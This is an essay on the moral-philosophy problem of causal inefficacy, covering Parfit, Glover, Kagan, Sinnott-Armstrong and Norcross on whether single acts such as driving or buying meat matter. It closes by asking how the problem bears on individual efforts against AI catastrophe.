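# The causal inefficacy problem in climate and consumer ethics, and what it implies for individual work against AI catastrophe

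## Why a single act seems to make no difference

In moral philosophy, the inefficacy problem concerns harms that many people together cause or could prevent. If enough people drove less, flew less or stopped buying factory-farmed meat, they would prevent a great deal of harm. Yet giving up one car journey or one chicken seems to change nothing, so it is hard to say what reason anyone has to do so. Philosophers also call this the problem of collective harm or collective impact, and they raise it about voting, charity and cheap clothing as well as the climate.

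Much of the discussion starts from an imaginary case, Drops of Water, which the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, adapted from an earlier one by Jonathan Glover. Ten thousand men lie in a desert, in intensely painful thirst. Ten thousand other people stand near the desert, each with a pint of water. They cannot go in themselves, but they can pour their pints into a cart, and the driver will share out whatever is in it equally among the men. If everyone pours, each man drinks a pint. But one person's pint, split ten thousand ways, gives each man one ten-thousandth of a pint. That is about a drop, and one drop more or less seems too little to change how anyone feels. (Parfit's own text has a thousand men and a thousandth of a pint. The larger numbers come from Julia Nefsky, a philosopher at the University of Toronto who has worked on the problem over a series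 of papers.)

Someone with a pint can reason in the following steps, adapted from Nefsky's *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023).

1. Whether or not I add my pint, the men will suffer just as much.
2. If the men will suffer just as much either way, then adding my pint is useless as a way of relieving their suffering.
3. If adding my pint is useless as a way of relieving their suffering, I have no reason to add it.
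4. So I have no reason to add my pint.

All ten thousand people can reason in the same way, and if they all act on the conclusion, the cart leaves empty. Hardly anyone accepts this result, but philosophers disagree about which premise is false, and they have attacked each of them. Some deny that the men will suffer just as much either way. Nefsky attacks the step from "no difference" to "useless", arguing that an act can help without making a difference. Others grant that the pint is useless and look for a reason to give it anyway.

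### Where the problem came from

Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, examined several excuses. A scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons admits it would be better if nobody did the work, but points out that someone else will if he refuses. A citizen stays home on election day because one vote never changes anything. A householder runs an electric heater during a power shortage, which may leave the whole community without electricity for a hundredth of a second longer.

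Glover thought that a citizen's vote and a householder's heater involve different kinds of threshold. An election has what he called an absolute threshold. If the rival candidate has 1,000 votes, 999 votes lose and 1,001 win, so a vote affects the result only if it carries the count up to or over that line. The heater adds a little to a harm that grows by degrees, and the only threshold involved is the point at which people could notice the addition, which Glover called a discrimination threshold.

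Glover argued that a harm too small to notice is still a harm. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's bowl. A week later the bandits have some scruples about raiding again, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. Each bowl holds a hundred beans and nobody can detect the loss of one, so each bandit believes he has harmed no one, but the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before. Glover concluded that where harm is a matter of degree and a hundred acts together do a noticeable harm, each act does a hundredth of it, and each person is responsible for that share. He called this the principle of divisibility. Drops of Water has the same structure, with a gift in place of a theft. Parfit used it to argue against the belief that effects too small for anyone to notice cannot make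 an act right or wrong, which he considered a very serious mistake.

### Why it troubles consequentialists

Consequentialists hold that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences, so they have difficulty explaining what is wrong with an act that seems to make no difference. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan 2011) illustrates this with two factories. The first factory's owner releases poison into a stream, and a girl in the village below drinks the water and dies. A consequentialist can easily explain why this is wrong, since the girl would have lived if the owner had acted otherwise. The second factory has a chimney so tall that the wind scatters its toxins across a continent, and no one breathes in more than a single molecule from it, which is too little to affect anyone's health. But thousands of factories like it together make many people ill. It seems that if any one owner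 had stopped, people would be just as ill.

In the usual objections to consequentialism, someone harms an innocent person for the sake of a greater good, and critics say the act is wrong even though its results are good. A convinced consequentialist can dismiss these objections because the results are good, but can't dismiss the chimney case this way. The pollution seems wrong precisely because of its results, yet no single owner's act has a bad result. Since consequentialism judges acts only by their results, it seems, in Kagan's phrase, to "fail even by its own lights".

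The problem also arises for people who reject consequentialism. As Budolfson (2018) points out in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, most of them still think that an act's effects on others' welfare give some reason for or against it, and they too would like to use such effects to explain what is wrong with buying a factory-farmed chicken. Budolfson adds that an appeal to complicity may also fail, because if one purchase makes no difference to what a farm earns, it is unclear how the buyer has supported the farm. In *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, Venkatesh (2023) says that most people, whatever theory they hold, feel a conflict between believing that they ought to join collective efforts to make things better and believing that it matters a great deal whether what they do makes any difference.

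### Expected effect and average effect

Much of the dispute is about two quantities. The expected effect of an act is the sum of its possible effects, each multiplied by its probability. The average effect is the total effect of all acts of that kind, divided by the number of acts.

In an invented town, 1,000 households each light a fire on a cold night. The smoke causes 500 days of illness across the town if it passes a certain density, and none if it doesn't. Tonight it passes that density, so the average effect of a fire is 500 days divided by 1,000, or half a day of illness. If one householder thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that her fire will be the one that takes the smoke past the critical density, its expected effect is 500 × 1/1,000, which is also half a day. But if she knows that the smoke on such nights is always far past that density, and so puts her chance at 1 in 100,000,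 the expected effect is 0.005 days, or about seven minutes, while the average effect is still half a day.

So the two numbers can match, but their definitions don't guarantee it. Budolfson and the defenders of Kagan's expected-value argument from thresholds disagree mainly about whether the numbers match for products like meat.

Parfit argued against skipping the probabilities and assigning each person an average share of the group's effect, because that share doesn't show what difference her own act makes. Suppose four people are enough to rescue a hundred trapped miners, and four are already on their way. A fifth person could join them, or she could go elsewhere and save ten other people whom nobody else will reach. If she joins, her share of the rescue is a hundred lives divided by five, or twenty, which is more than ten. But her joining would save no additional miners, and the ten others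 would die. Kagan makes the same objection to dividing up blame for pollution. Glover's principle of divisibility is less vulnerable to it, because he applied the principle only to harms that grow by degrees and not to all-or-nothing outcomes such as elections.

The distinction also matters for stating the inefficacy argument. Nevin Chellappah's *Collective Action & Climate Change*, an article in *Philosophy Now*, sets out a climate version of the argument in order to reject it. The argument's first premise is that individual emissions have zero *expected* effects on climate change. This is a much stronger claim than most people mean when they say their flight won't matter. A traveller can be nearly certain that one flight will harm nobody and still think its expected effect is well above zero, just as someone who plays Russian roulette with another person's life does expected harm even when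 the gun does not fire.

### Triggering cases and imperceptible-difference cases

Kagan asks how many acts can together do harm when each alone does none, and finds two mechanisms. In one, the triggering case, most acts change nothing, but at some point the total crosses a threshold and a large change follows. His example is a village that lives off a small lake. If a few people each take an extra fish, the stock recovers. But at some unknown number, one more fish makes the population crash, and the village suffers. Somebody's fish was pivotal, meaning that the outcome would have been different without it, but each villager can say that it was very probably not theirs.

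In an imperceptible-difference case, each act changes some physical quantity, but too slightly for anyone affected to notice. Kagan imagines a victim wired to a machine with a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person. Every switch adds a little current. With all of them on, the pain is tremendous, but the victim cannot tell 778 switches from 777. Drops of Water appears to work the same way, except that each act adds water instead of current, and the effect is relief instead of pain.

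A villager at the lake has some chance of taking the fish that triggers the disaster, so the expected harm of taking one fish is that chance multiplied by the size of the disaster. But if no single switch could ever change what the victim feels, the expected effect of one switch on the pain is zero. Kagan therefore thinks imperceptible-difference cases are harder for a consequentialist than triggering cases. He also thinks that many real cases mix the two, and that some cases that look imperceptible are really triggering cases. The chimneys may be an example, if there is a number of molecules at which a person falls ill.

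Venkatesh describes another way an act can make no difference, regardless of its size. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George who is offered a job in chemical weapons research and knows that another chemist will take it if he declines. The job has a large effect on what weapons get made. But if the other chemist would do equivalent work, George's refusal changes nothing, and its expected effect is also zero because somebody is certain to take the job. This is the problem of replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do what a person declines to do.

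### Reasons that depend on the outcome, and cases where it is settled

Nefsky sorts replies to the inefficacy problem by the kind of reason they offer. An instrumental reason rests on an act's possible influence on the outcome. For example, one might pour the water because it could help relieve the men's thirst. A non-instrumental reason rests on something else, such as that pouring expresses solidarity, or that keeping the pint would be unfair to those who gave theirs. Asker (2023) notes in *The problem of collective impact* that this division is different from the one between consequentialists and their opponents. One can reject consequentialism and still think that the best reason to pour is that the water might help.

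Nefsky argues that non-instrumental reasons cannot solve the problem on their own. Suppose a friend says that by pouring in your pint you would be doing your part in the rescue. If the pint is useless to the rescue, it is hard to see why pouring it counts as doing your part. If the friend says instead that pouring shows concern for the men, you could also show concern by holding up a banner with a kind message and keeping your water, and if everyone did that the men would go on suffering. We still need to explain why each person has a reason to do the very thing that would relieve the men if enough people did it.

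She also argues by comparing open cases, in which the outcome still depends on what people do, with closed cases, in which it is already settled. Drops of Water is open. Her variant, Certain Water, is closed, because Bill Gates has installed a perfectly reliable machine that will fill the cart to the top after everyone has had a chance to pour. The men will get all the water they need whatever anyone does. Surely there is more reason to give up a pint in Drops of Water than in Certain Water. But if pouring is equally useless in both, and the reason to pour has nothing to do with usefulness, it is hard to see where the extra reason could come from.

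A defender of expressive reasons might answer that keeping one's pint shows indifference when the men's relief is in doubt, but not when the machine is standing by. That seems right, but it probably supports Nefsky's view. Keeping the pint looks callous when relief is in doubt because the pint might have done some good, and that is an instrumental reason.

Nefsky and Venkatesh disagree about how to classify George's case. Venkatesh treats it as another case of inefficacy. Nefsky treats it as a closed case, which raises the separate question of why anyone should avoid being a cause of harm that will happen regardless. An answer to that question need not apply to the water cart. The disagreement matters in practice because real applicants are seldom certain that an equally able rival will step in, and any doubt about this makes the case at least partly open.

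### From carbon and chickens to AI

AI catastrophe here means human extinction, or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects, caused by artificial intelligence. It is a special case of what philosophers call existential catastrophe. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) lists advanced AI among the technologies that arguably threaten one. Greaves starts with premature extinction ("premature" because humanity will eventually die out anyway), then widens the concept to include outcomes about as bad that leave survivors, such as a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently. Philosophers dispute how bad extinction would be, partly because they disagree about whether it is a loss if future people never exist.

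Writers on AI risk already describe it as a collective-action problem, but a slightly different one from the inefficacy problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) discusses actors' incentive to free-ride on others' investment in safety, and how little one company's strong security protects anyone if its competitors release vulnerable systems. A free-riding company gains by leaving the work to others, whereas the inefficacy problem arises even for people who don't want that gain and would gladly do their share if it did any good.

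Such a person might donate to an AI safety organisation, take up a career in safety research, or vote or campaign for a policy that would lower the risk. She might also leave or turn down a job at a company that builds advanced AI, or stop paying for an AI product. Nefsky, Kagan and Venkatesh were not writing about these acts, so any classification of them is an inference. A vote has a sharp threshold. A job she refuses may go to the next applicant, as George's would, and cancelling a subscription seems much like not buying a chicken. Donations and research careers are harder to classify. A catastrophe either happens or does not, which suggests a triggering case, but nobody can name the number of researchers that would avert it.

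What reason does one person have to act when only the acts of many seem to matter? Do philosophers' answers about driving, flying and buying meat also apply to a donation, a career, a vote or a refusal aimed at preventing an AI catastrophe?

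## Sinnott-Armstrong's case against a duty to cut one's own emissions

One possible answer is that people have no duty to act in such cases, at least not by changing their own consumption. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong defended this view about greenhouse gases in *It's Not My Fault* (2005), and many later writers on the subject start by replying to him.

For his example, Sinnott-Armstrong picked a drive that has very little to justify it. On a beautiful Sunday afternoon, someone drives a gas-guzzling SUV purely for fun, not to run an errand or cure a depression. She could have taken a hybrid, but it has less power. If even this drive breaks no moral obligation, driving to work presumably doesn't either.

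He looks for a general moral principle that would forbid the drive, rejecting any that doesn't cover it or that would also condemn acts that seem innocent. He concludes that no defensible principle obliges individuals to reduce their emissions.

### Why he denies that the drive causes harm

The obvious candidate is a principle against causing harm to others. Sinnott-Armstrong argues that the drive doesn't fall under it, because the drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for climate change. Climate change will happen even if the driver stays at home, and no matter how often she drove, she wouldn't change the climate unless a great many other people also emitted.

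He accepts that these two tests miss some causes. In his example, five people are pushing a car off a cliff with a passenger locked inside. Three would be enough, but a sixth joins them. Her push is neither necessary nor sufficient for the death, yet he counts it as a cause because she intends to harm the passenger and her act is unusual. He illustrates the second reason with a match, which needs both friction and oxygen to light. We say that striking it caused the fire because oxygen is usually present and friction isn't. The Sunday driver intends no harm, and plenty of people drive for fun, so he sees no reason to single out her drive as a cause among the other conditions behind climate change.

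He also thinks that driving is like pouring a quart of water into a river that torrential rain is about to flood. The quart doesn't cause the flood. Pouring in cyanide would be different because someone downstream might drink it and die, whereas greenhouse gases do no harm in small quantities. He doubts that the exhaust from one drive warms the planet at all. Even if it does so by an infinitesimal amount, warming hurts people only through storms, droughts, heatwaves and the like, and nobody can trace any of these to one drive.

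Sinnott-Armstrong accepts that harms can be imperceptible. He would say that someone who filled a squirt gun by taking one drop of water from each of a thousand men dying of thirst had harmed them, although none of them would notice. Glover made much the same point with the bandits and the beans. But Sinnott-Armstrong thinks the drive doesn't cause even an imperceptible harm, because no person or animal is worse off for it.

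### The other principles

Sinnott-Armstrong rejects the argument that the drive is wrong because it contributes to climate change and so makes it worse. He replies that climate change gets worse only if it hurts more people or animals, and that the drive hurts none. He also rejects the argument that the drive sets a bad example, because he thinks climate change is too large for the driver and a few imitators to affect.

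Sinnott-Armstrong also rejects the principle that an act is wrong if it would be worse for everyone to do the same. It would be disastrous if nobody had children, yet a couple who decide not to have any do nothing wrong. Kantian versions of the principle ask whether the driver could will that everyone act on her maxim, the policy behind her action. Skjerve and Lavik (2019), in *Don't Join the Joyride*, are not convinced that Sinnott-Armstrong refutes these versions.

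As for virtue, Sinnott-Armstrong asks what vice a person shows by enjoying a drive that harms nobody. He agrees that the world would be better if people were more moderate and loved nature more, but he thinks this doesn't mean each immoderate act violates an obligation.

The group principle forbids acts that make a person a member of a group whose acts together cause harm. Sinnott-Armstrong says this begs the question, and he offers two counterexamples. Everyone in an airport is talking loudly, and some people miss their flights because they can't hear the announcements. One more traveller says, fairly loudly, that he wishes everyone would be quiet. That doesn't seem immoral, because people will miss their flights whatever he does. It also isn't wrong to cash a $600 cheque that the government has sent to everybody, even if the total bill will force the government to cut programmes for the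 poor.

The claim that wasteful driving ought to be illegal doesn't establish that individuals have a duty to avoid it now. Someone can think that the government should raise petrol taxes without having to pay the higher rate before it does.

Sinnott-Armstrong allows that it may be morally better not to drive, that people who avoid wasting fuel deserve praise, and that those who waste it regularly should perhaps feel guilty. He also thinks that governments, especially that of the United States, have a duty to deal with climate change, and that individuals have a duty to get them to do it. But he holds that when a government fails to act, its citizens don't have to do its work themselves. If the state neglects an unsafe bridge, no citizen has to go out and fill in a crack, even if the bridge would be safe if everyone filled one. In his teaching notes on *It's Not My Fault*, the philosopher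 Ned Hettinger asks how guilt can be appropriate if the driver has broken no obligation, and whether the same arguments would excuse political inaction.

### What the 2018 paper added

In *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018) named the Sunday drive "joyguzzling" and restated the thesis more carefully. They hold that there is no moral requirement to refrain from emitting reasonable amounts of greenhouse gas solely to enjoy oneself, but they do not deny that there is *some* moral reason not to joyguzzle. Someone who violates a moral requirement without justification or excuse acts wrongly and becomes liable to condemnation, anger or guilt.

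They also added factors that can make an unnecessary act count as a harm. In their example, 23 senators stab Caesar, though perhaps ten or twenty stabs would have been enough to kill him. Brutus could truthfully say that Caesar would have died without his stab. They argue that Brutus is still responsible because the senators conspired, each meant to kill Caesar, and each stabbed him, whereas joyguzzlers do nothing comparable.

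Some critics estimate the harm a single drive does. Suppose that raising the concentration of carbon dioxide by 100 parts per million within a few decades causes total suffering S. One drive raises it by about one part per quintillion, or 10⁻¹⁸. Since 100 parts per million is 10⁻⁴, the drive accounts for 10⁻¹⁸ ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹⁴ of the rise, and so, the critics say, for S/10¹⁴ of suffering. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong object that this assumes a drive's share of the suffering equals its share of the rise. Like Parfit and Kagan, they consider the difference an additional act makes, not its share of the total.

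They think the difference may be zero because climate change may be an emergent effect, one that a whole produces although its parts do not. Oil is slimy and yellowish, but a single molecule of it is neither. Similarly, they argue, large groups of greenhouse gas molecules cause dangerous climate impacts, but individual molecules don't cause little parts of those impacts. They recommend thinking about joyguzzles as we think about plucking one hair, which never makes a man bald. They admit that emergence is controversial in metaphysics and say only that their opponents haven't ruled it out.

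If that argument fails, they argue that because the world is emitting constantly, staying at home only delays the crossing of a threshold by a fraction of a second. At 36 billion tonnes a year, humanity emits about 1,100 tonnes of carbon dioxide every second. Burning a gallon of petrol releases about nine kilograms, which the world emits in roughly eight millionths of a second.

Others, including John Broome, appeal to the drive's expected harm. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that adding oil to an engine lowers the probability that a moving part will fail, but they find it implausible that adding one molecule lowers it by 1 in 10²⁵. If small amounts don't change the probabilities, the expected harm of a drive may be zero too. They add that if any harm above zero were enough to create a requirement, we would have to give up cooked food and warm water.

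### Is the drive a cause?

The claim that intention and unusualness turn an act into a cause is probably the weakest part of the case. Vance (2025), in *Against Sinnott-Armstrong*, changes the motives of the people pushing the car off the cliff. Four are pushing when three would be enough, and all of them want only some light exercise, though they foresee that the passenger will die. A jogger joins in for the same reason. She doesn't intend the death and makes no difference to it, but she clearly acts wrongly. Skjerve and Lavik imagine Arthur, who hates humanity and runs a large petrol engine in his backyard for an hour every Sunday to damage the climate. His act is malicious and unusual, but it would be absurd to say that he causes climate change while a joyguzzler with the same emissions doesn't.

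Unusualness is no better as a test of whether an act causes harm. Slave-owning was once common, and slave owners still caused harm. Sinnott-Armstrong can answer this example, because owning a slave is sufficient for harm, so it doesn't matter whether it is unusual. He would have more trouble with membership of the Nazi party in 1930s Germany, which Skjerve and Lavik also mention. Membership was common, and one ordinary membership was neither necessary nor sufficient for what the party did. The match example doesn't support him either, since there would have been no fire without friction. It shows how people choose which of several causes to talk about, but it can't show that being unusual turns something into a cause.

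The NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), used by legal theorists, counts the sixth pusher as a cause whatever her motives. On this test, an act is a cause if it belongs to some set of actual conditions that was enough for the result and would not have been enough without the act. Her push and any two of the others form such a set. A drive passes the test only if it belongs to a set of emissions that was enough for a particular harm and would not have been enough without it. Sinnott-Armstrong could therefore give up intention and unusualness, adopt this better test, and still deny that the drive causes harm, provided that climate harms have no such exact thresholds. His denial would then depend heavily on the argument from emergence.

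### Can every addition make no difference?

Avram Hiller asked what causes climate change if individual drives don't. He thought "everyone's driving" would then have to be an odd entity that exists in addition to all the individual drives. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong more or less accept this, so their argument relies on emergence.

The blog post *Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020) makes an objection that seems decisive to me. A single addition to a group can bring about an emergent property. For example, 275 water molecules can form the crystal structure of ice, but 274 can't. Similarly, if the engine were run repeatedly with one more molecule of oil each time, it would fail with very little oil and survive with plenty, so there must be a first run in which it survives. Unlike baldness, which may have no exact boundary, an engine seizing or a seawall bursting is a physical event.

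The same holds if the outcome is a matter of chance. Let p(n) be the probability of some harm when there are n units of gas in the air. The total rise in probability, p(N) − p(0), is the sum of all the steps p(n) − p(n−1). If the total is above zero, the steps can't all be zero. But they needn't be equal, so a driver can't work out the size of her own step from the sum alone.

The comparison with sliminess is also physically inaccurate, because a single carbon dioxide molecule absorbs and re-emits heat radiation, while a single oil molecule isn't slimy.

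This objection is weaker against the timing argument. Even if one drive does burst the seawall, somebody else's emissions would have burst it a moment later. But this assumes that emissions will eventually carry the world past every threshold. Wherever the concentration peaks, some thresholds will lie just above the peak, and skipping one drive makes the peak very slightly lower. Skipping the drive therefore has a tiny chance of preventing a harm altogether, and the value of that chance depends on estimates of the damage that emissions do.

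### Has he ruled out every principle?

An argument by elimination can also fail if someone repairs one of the rejected principles. Vance finds it plausible that individual emissions are harmless, but he repairs the group principle. On his version it is wrong, other things being equal, to join in a harmful collective activity if the harm is severe, one intends or at least foresees it, and staying out requires little sacrifice. He then adds details to the airport example. The staff are trying to page a passenger who is carrying a kidney for a transplant, and they have handed out fliers warning that the noise is likely to do harm. She misses her flight and the patient dies. With these details, it no longer seems innocent to have added to the noise.

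Sinnott-Armstrong might answer that the people pushing at the cliff share one car and one victim, whereas drivers are spread across continents and decades and don't act together. The difference is real, but he would have to explain why it matters morally, and the jogger case shows that intention alone can't explain it.

Skjerve and Lavik describe another case with the features that are supposed to excuse joyguzzling. Two men are going from drugstore to drugstore buying Sudafed, apparently to make methamphetamine. If a pharmacist refuses to sell it to them, they will just go to the next shop. Selling Sudafed is common, the pharmacist doesn't want anyone to make drugs, and the sale makes no difference, yet it seems wrong to sell. Skjerve and Lavik conclude that there are obligations in every case with these features, including joyguzzling.

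I think Sinnott-Armstrong can resist this. The pharmacist knowingly supplies two particular people who are planning a crime, whereas the driver doesn't assist anyone's wrongdoing. The sale also makes no difference because another shop would make it instead, as with George the chemist, and nothing in the story depends on a total reaching a threshold. The pharmacist's case may be a better guide to whether someone should take a job building dangerous AI than to whether she should go for a drive.

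Skjerve and Lavik's second argument doesn't depend on a single drive having any effect. They say that a person has a *heteronomous* obligation if her community has good moral reason to enforce a norm through praise, blame and shame, even if she has no sufficient reason of her own to comply. Driving for fun does severe harm in aggregate, so a community has reason to disapprove of it. The argument bears on Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong's view because they tie moral requirements to sanctions. But they limit their thesis to present circumstances and grant that a near-universal norm against joyguzzling might create a requirement. They can therefore accept that people should promote such a norm, just as people might promote a petrol tax, and still deny that the driver does wrong before the norm exists.

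Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong don't deny that there is *some* moral reason not to joyguzzle, and later defenders of the intuition that frivolous emissions are wrong start from this concession. They argue that an act is wrong if there is a significant moral reason against it and no moral reason of any weight in its favour. The reason could come from virtue or fairness, so they don't need to settle whether one drive causes harm. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong have a partial answer, because people often have a moral reason to do more than morality requires, such as giving to a particular charity. The reason they leave open might also be trivial, which would not be enough for their critics. But if it is significant, they need to explain why acting on it is optional when the driver would give up only an afternoon's fun.

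## Kagan's expected-value argument from thresholds

Kagan argues that in triggering cases, consequentialists can object to a purchase because it risks harm, even if they can't show that it does harm. Buying a chicken will almost certainly change nothing, but it has a small chance of changing a great deal. If the expected harm is greater than the pleasure of eating the chicken, a consequentialist can condemn the purchase.

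### Singer's and Norcross's versions

The argument is about thirty years older than Kagan's paper. In *Utilitarianism and Vegetarianism* (1980), the philosopher Peter Singer withdrew a claim he had made in his book *Animal Liberation*, that each vegetarian lowers demand for meat and so reduces the number of animals farmers breed. His critics had persuaded him that producers don't respond to the loss of one customer among millions. But he argued that producers must respond to the loss of a large number, so there must be points at which one more vegetarian means one fewer farm. In his made-up example, 10,000 vegetarians are enough to prevent one chicken farm, which saves 100,000 birds. Each vegetarian then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000 birds, which a utilitarian should value as highly as the certainty of saving ten.

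In *Puppies, Pigs, and People*, Norcross (2004) supposed that 250 million Americans each eat 25 chickens a year, and that the industry cuts production, by 250,000 birds a year, only when another 10,000 people give up chicken. A new vegetarian has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering the cut, so she saves 250,000 ÷ 10,000 = 25 birds a year in expectation, the number she used to eat. Norcross had no idea whether 10,000 was the right figure, but he thought it didn't matter, because a larger threshold would bring a larger cut.

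To show that small chances matter, he pointed out that the emergency exits on a given plane have far less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving anyone in a given week. We would still be outraged if an airline knowingly flew the plane with broken exits. Some of that outrage might be about the airline breaking rules, but the rules exist because of rare crashes.

Norcross, in *The Impotence of the Causal Impotence Objection*, recalls a physicist who told a television interviewer that a new particle collider had at most about a one in ten million chance of destroying the planet. The physicist meant this to be reassuring, but with seven billion people alive, that chance comes to 700 expected deaths. Norcross adds that people have told him the figure was wildly wrong and that there was no reason to put the probability above zero. He thinks the inefficacy objection persists mostly because people confuse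 very small chances with no chance.

He also argues in his 2004 paper that a new vegetarian who isn't the ten-thousandth still brings the next threshold closer. If 10,000 people convert each year, one extra convert brings the threshold forward by a ten-thousandth of a year, or about 53 minutes. If the industry cut production the moment the number of vegetarians reached the threshold, those 53 minutes would spare 250,000 ÷ 10,000 = 25 birds, the same number as before. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong treated a similar delay as a reason to think that one drive hardly matters, but a delay does matter if animals are suffering in the meantime. However, farms raise chickens in batches, so 53 minutes would usually make no difference but occasionally save a whole batch. The argument from timing therefore also relies on a small chance of a large effect.

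### The butcher's crates

Kagan first imagines a butcher who phones the farm after every sale and tells them to raise and slaughter another chicken. Buying a chicken from him would cause another chicken to suffer. Real butchers don't track their sales this closely, but they have to track them to some extent to know how much to order. Suppose that chickens come in crates of 25 and the butcher orders a new crate each time he has sold 25. Then only every 25th sale leads to an order, and it makes no difference to him whether he has sold 7, 13 or 23.

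Now suppose a light over the counter turns yellow when he has sold 24. A customer who sees a green light can buy a chicken without affecting any animal, but one who sees yellow knows her purchase will condemn another 25 chickens. Real shops have no such light, so a customer knows only that she has a 1 in 25 chance of affecting 25 chickens. The expected effect is 25 × 1/25, or one chicken, the same as if the butcher phoned the farm after every sale. Kagan assumes that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than the customer gains from eating it instead of a vegetarian meal.

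The argument works for any threshold T, not just 25. A butcher who regularly ordered fewer chickens than he sold would run out, and one who ordered more would have to throw away rotting ones, so every T sales must lead him to order about T chickens. The customer then has a 1 in T chance of affecting about T chickens, so the expected effect of her purchase is about one chicken. She can know this without knowing how likely her purchase is to have any effect.

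The same arithmetic works for longer supply chains. Kagan notes that the butcher really calls a supplier, who calls the farm only after enough grocers have ordered. If the supplier waits for orders totaling 40 crates and then orders 1,000 chickens, the customer's chance of triggering that order is 1/25 × 1/40, or 1 in 1,000, and the expected effect is still one chicken.

The cancelling works only if a higher threshold brings a larger response. Aylsworth and Pham (2020), in *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence*, adapt Norcross's example of a restaurant that improves the taste of its chocolate mousse with a hormone from tortured puppies. One company tortures one puppy for every 10 orders, and a more efficient company tortures one for every 100,000. An order from the efficient company has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of harming a puppy, and Aylsworth and Pham think avoiding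 such a small risk would take more caution than we expect of drivers. But the efficient company also tortures far fewer puppies per serving. At both companies, the expected harm of an order equals the average harm, as it does in Kagan's butcher example.

Aylsworth and Pham's more realistic example also fits Kagan's argument. A burger chain gets 4,560 burgers from each steer and rounds its daily order up to a whole number of steers. Ignoring waste, each burger has a 1 in 4,560 chance of adding a steer to the order, however many customers the chain has. A man who ate one burger every Friday for thirty years would eat 1,560, which gives him roughly a 3 in 10 chance of affecting at least one steer, though Aylsworth and Pham say he would be highly unlikely to affect any. His expected effect is about a third of a steer, which is also how much beef he would eat.

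### Why the number of buyers matters

Kagan then corrects his claim that only the 25th buyer makes a difference. If exactly 25 people buy chickens today, the butcher orders another crate. All 25 buyers are pivotal, because if any one of them had gone home, whether the third or the 25th, he would have sold only 24 and wouldn't have ordered the crate.

If 67 people buy chickens, none of them is pivotal, because the butcher orders two crates whether he sells 66 or 67. This includes the 50th buyer. Her purchase prompts the second order, but if she hadn't bought a chicken, the next customer's purchase would have prompted it instead. If exactly 50 or 150 people buy chickens, every buyer is pivotal, because one fewer sale would have meant one fewer crate.

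Whether a purchase makes a difference therefore depends on the size of the whole cohort, Kagan's word for the people who buy chickens at that shop that day, and not on the buyer's place in the queue. A buyer has a 1 in 25 chance of belonging to a cohort whose size is an exact multiple of 25. If she does, staying away would have spared 25 chickens, so the expected effect is still one chicken.

These effects can add up to more than the total, so they aren't shares of it. On a day with 50 buyers, each can truly say that 25 fewer chickens would have suffered without her purchase. Added together, that makes 1,250 chickens, although the butcher ordered only 50. The figures are consistent because each buyer compares what happened with what would have happened if she alone had stayed away.

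The 50th of 67 buyers would be replaced, like George the chemist in Venkatesh's discussion. But George is certain he would be replaced, whereas an ordinary shopper doesn't know whether enough others will buy chickens to make her purchase redundant, so she still has a chance of being pivotal.

Kagan allows that the size of the cohort sometimes doesn't matter. For example, if each of a hundred people who text while driving has a separate 1 in 100 chance of hitting a pedestrian, only a driver who hits someone makes a difference.

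### The general formula

Suppose that n people act in the same way and together do an amount of harm B and an amount of good g, both written as positive numbers. Each act does g/n of good for certain and has a 1 in n chance of triggering all the harm. The expected value of one act, compared with not doing it, is

(1/n)(g/n − B) + ((n − 1)/n)(g/n) = (g − B)/n.

The expected value of a purchase is negative whenever the total harm is greater than the total good. For example, if 25 chickens each suffer 100 units and each buyer gains 4 units of pleasure, then B is 2,500, g is 100, and the expected value is −96.

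Kagan's printed formula adds B where the formula here subtracts it, and simplifies to g/n + B/n. He then says the result is negative because B is greater than g. But B must be negative for the sum to make sense and positive for the comparison to. This slip in notation doesn't undermine the argument.

If several acts each trigger part of the harm, each trigger does less damage, but any given act is more likely to be a trigger, so the expected harm stays the same. The formula doesn't cover imperceptible-difference cases, which Kagan treats separately.

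The expected harm, B/n, is also the average harm. Kagan refuses to get this figure merely by dividing up the total and derives it from probabilities instead, so it has to change when the probabilities do. Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, follows Budolfson in identifying the argument's underlying assumption that the expected effect of an act roughly equals the average effect of acts of that kind.

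Kagan says that consequentialism "condemns" such purchases but deliberately avoids saying that it forbids them. Most such purchases turn out well, since the buyer enjoys her dinner and no additional chicken suffers. He leaves open what is wrong with an act that has bad expected results but good actual ones.

### What the argument assumes

Kagan assumes that a buyer with no special information should think the size of her cohort is as likely to be a multiple of 25 as to be one more than a multiple, two more, and so on. This doesn't require her to think that three buyers are as likely as three hundred. If the shop sells about 200 chickens a day, with a standard deviation of 20, the chance that the total is a multiple of 25 is almost exactly 1 in 25.

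The assumption fails when the thresholds are far apart compared with her uncertainty. Suppose she knows that a shop always sells between 1,400 and 1,600 chickens a week and changes its order only at 1,000 and 2,000. Then she has practically no chance of making a difference. Budolfson objects, roughly, that real supply chains are more like this shop than like Kagan's.

Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, agree that thresholds alone don't guarantee a 1 in T chance of affecting T chickens, but they show that the argument doesn't need evenly spaced thresholds. Suppose a buyer thinks that every sales total between 9 and 10 billion chickens a year is equally likely. Her purchase raises the total by one, from a starting point she doesn't know, so its expected effect is the difference in production between 9 and 10 billion sales, divided by a billion. This average is the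 same even if most of the billion possible increases would change nothing. A similar result holds for less even probabilities, as long as they are sufficiently spread out.

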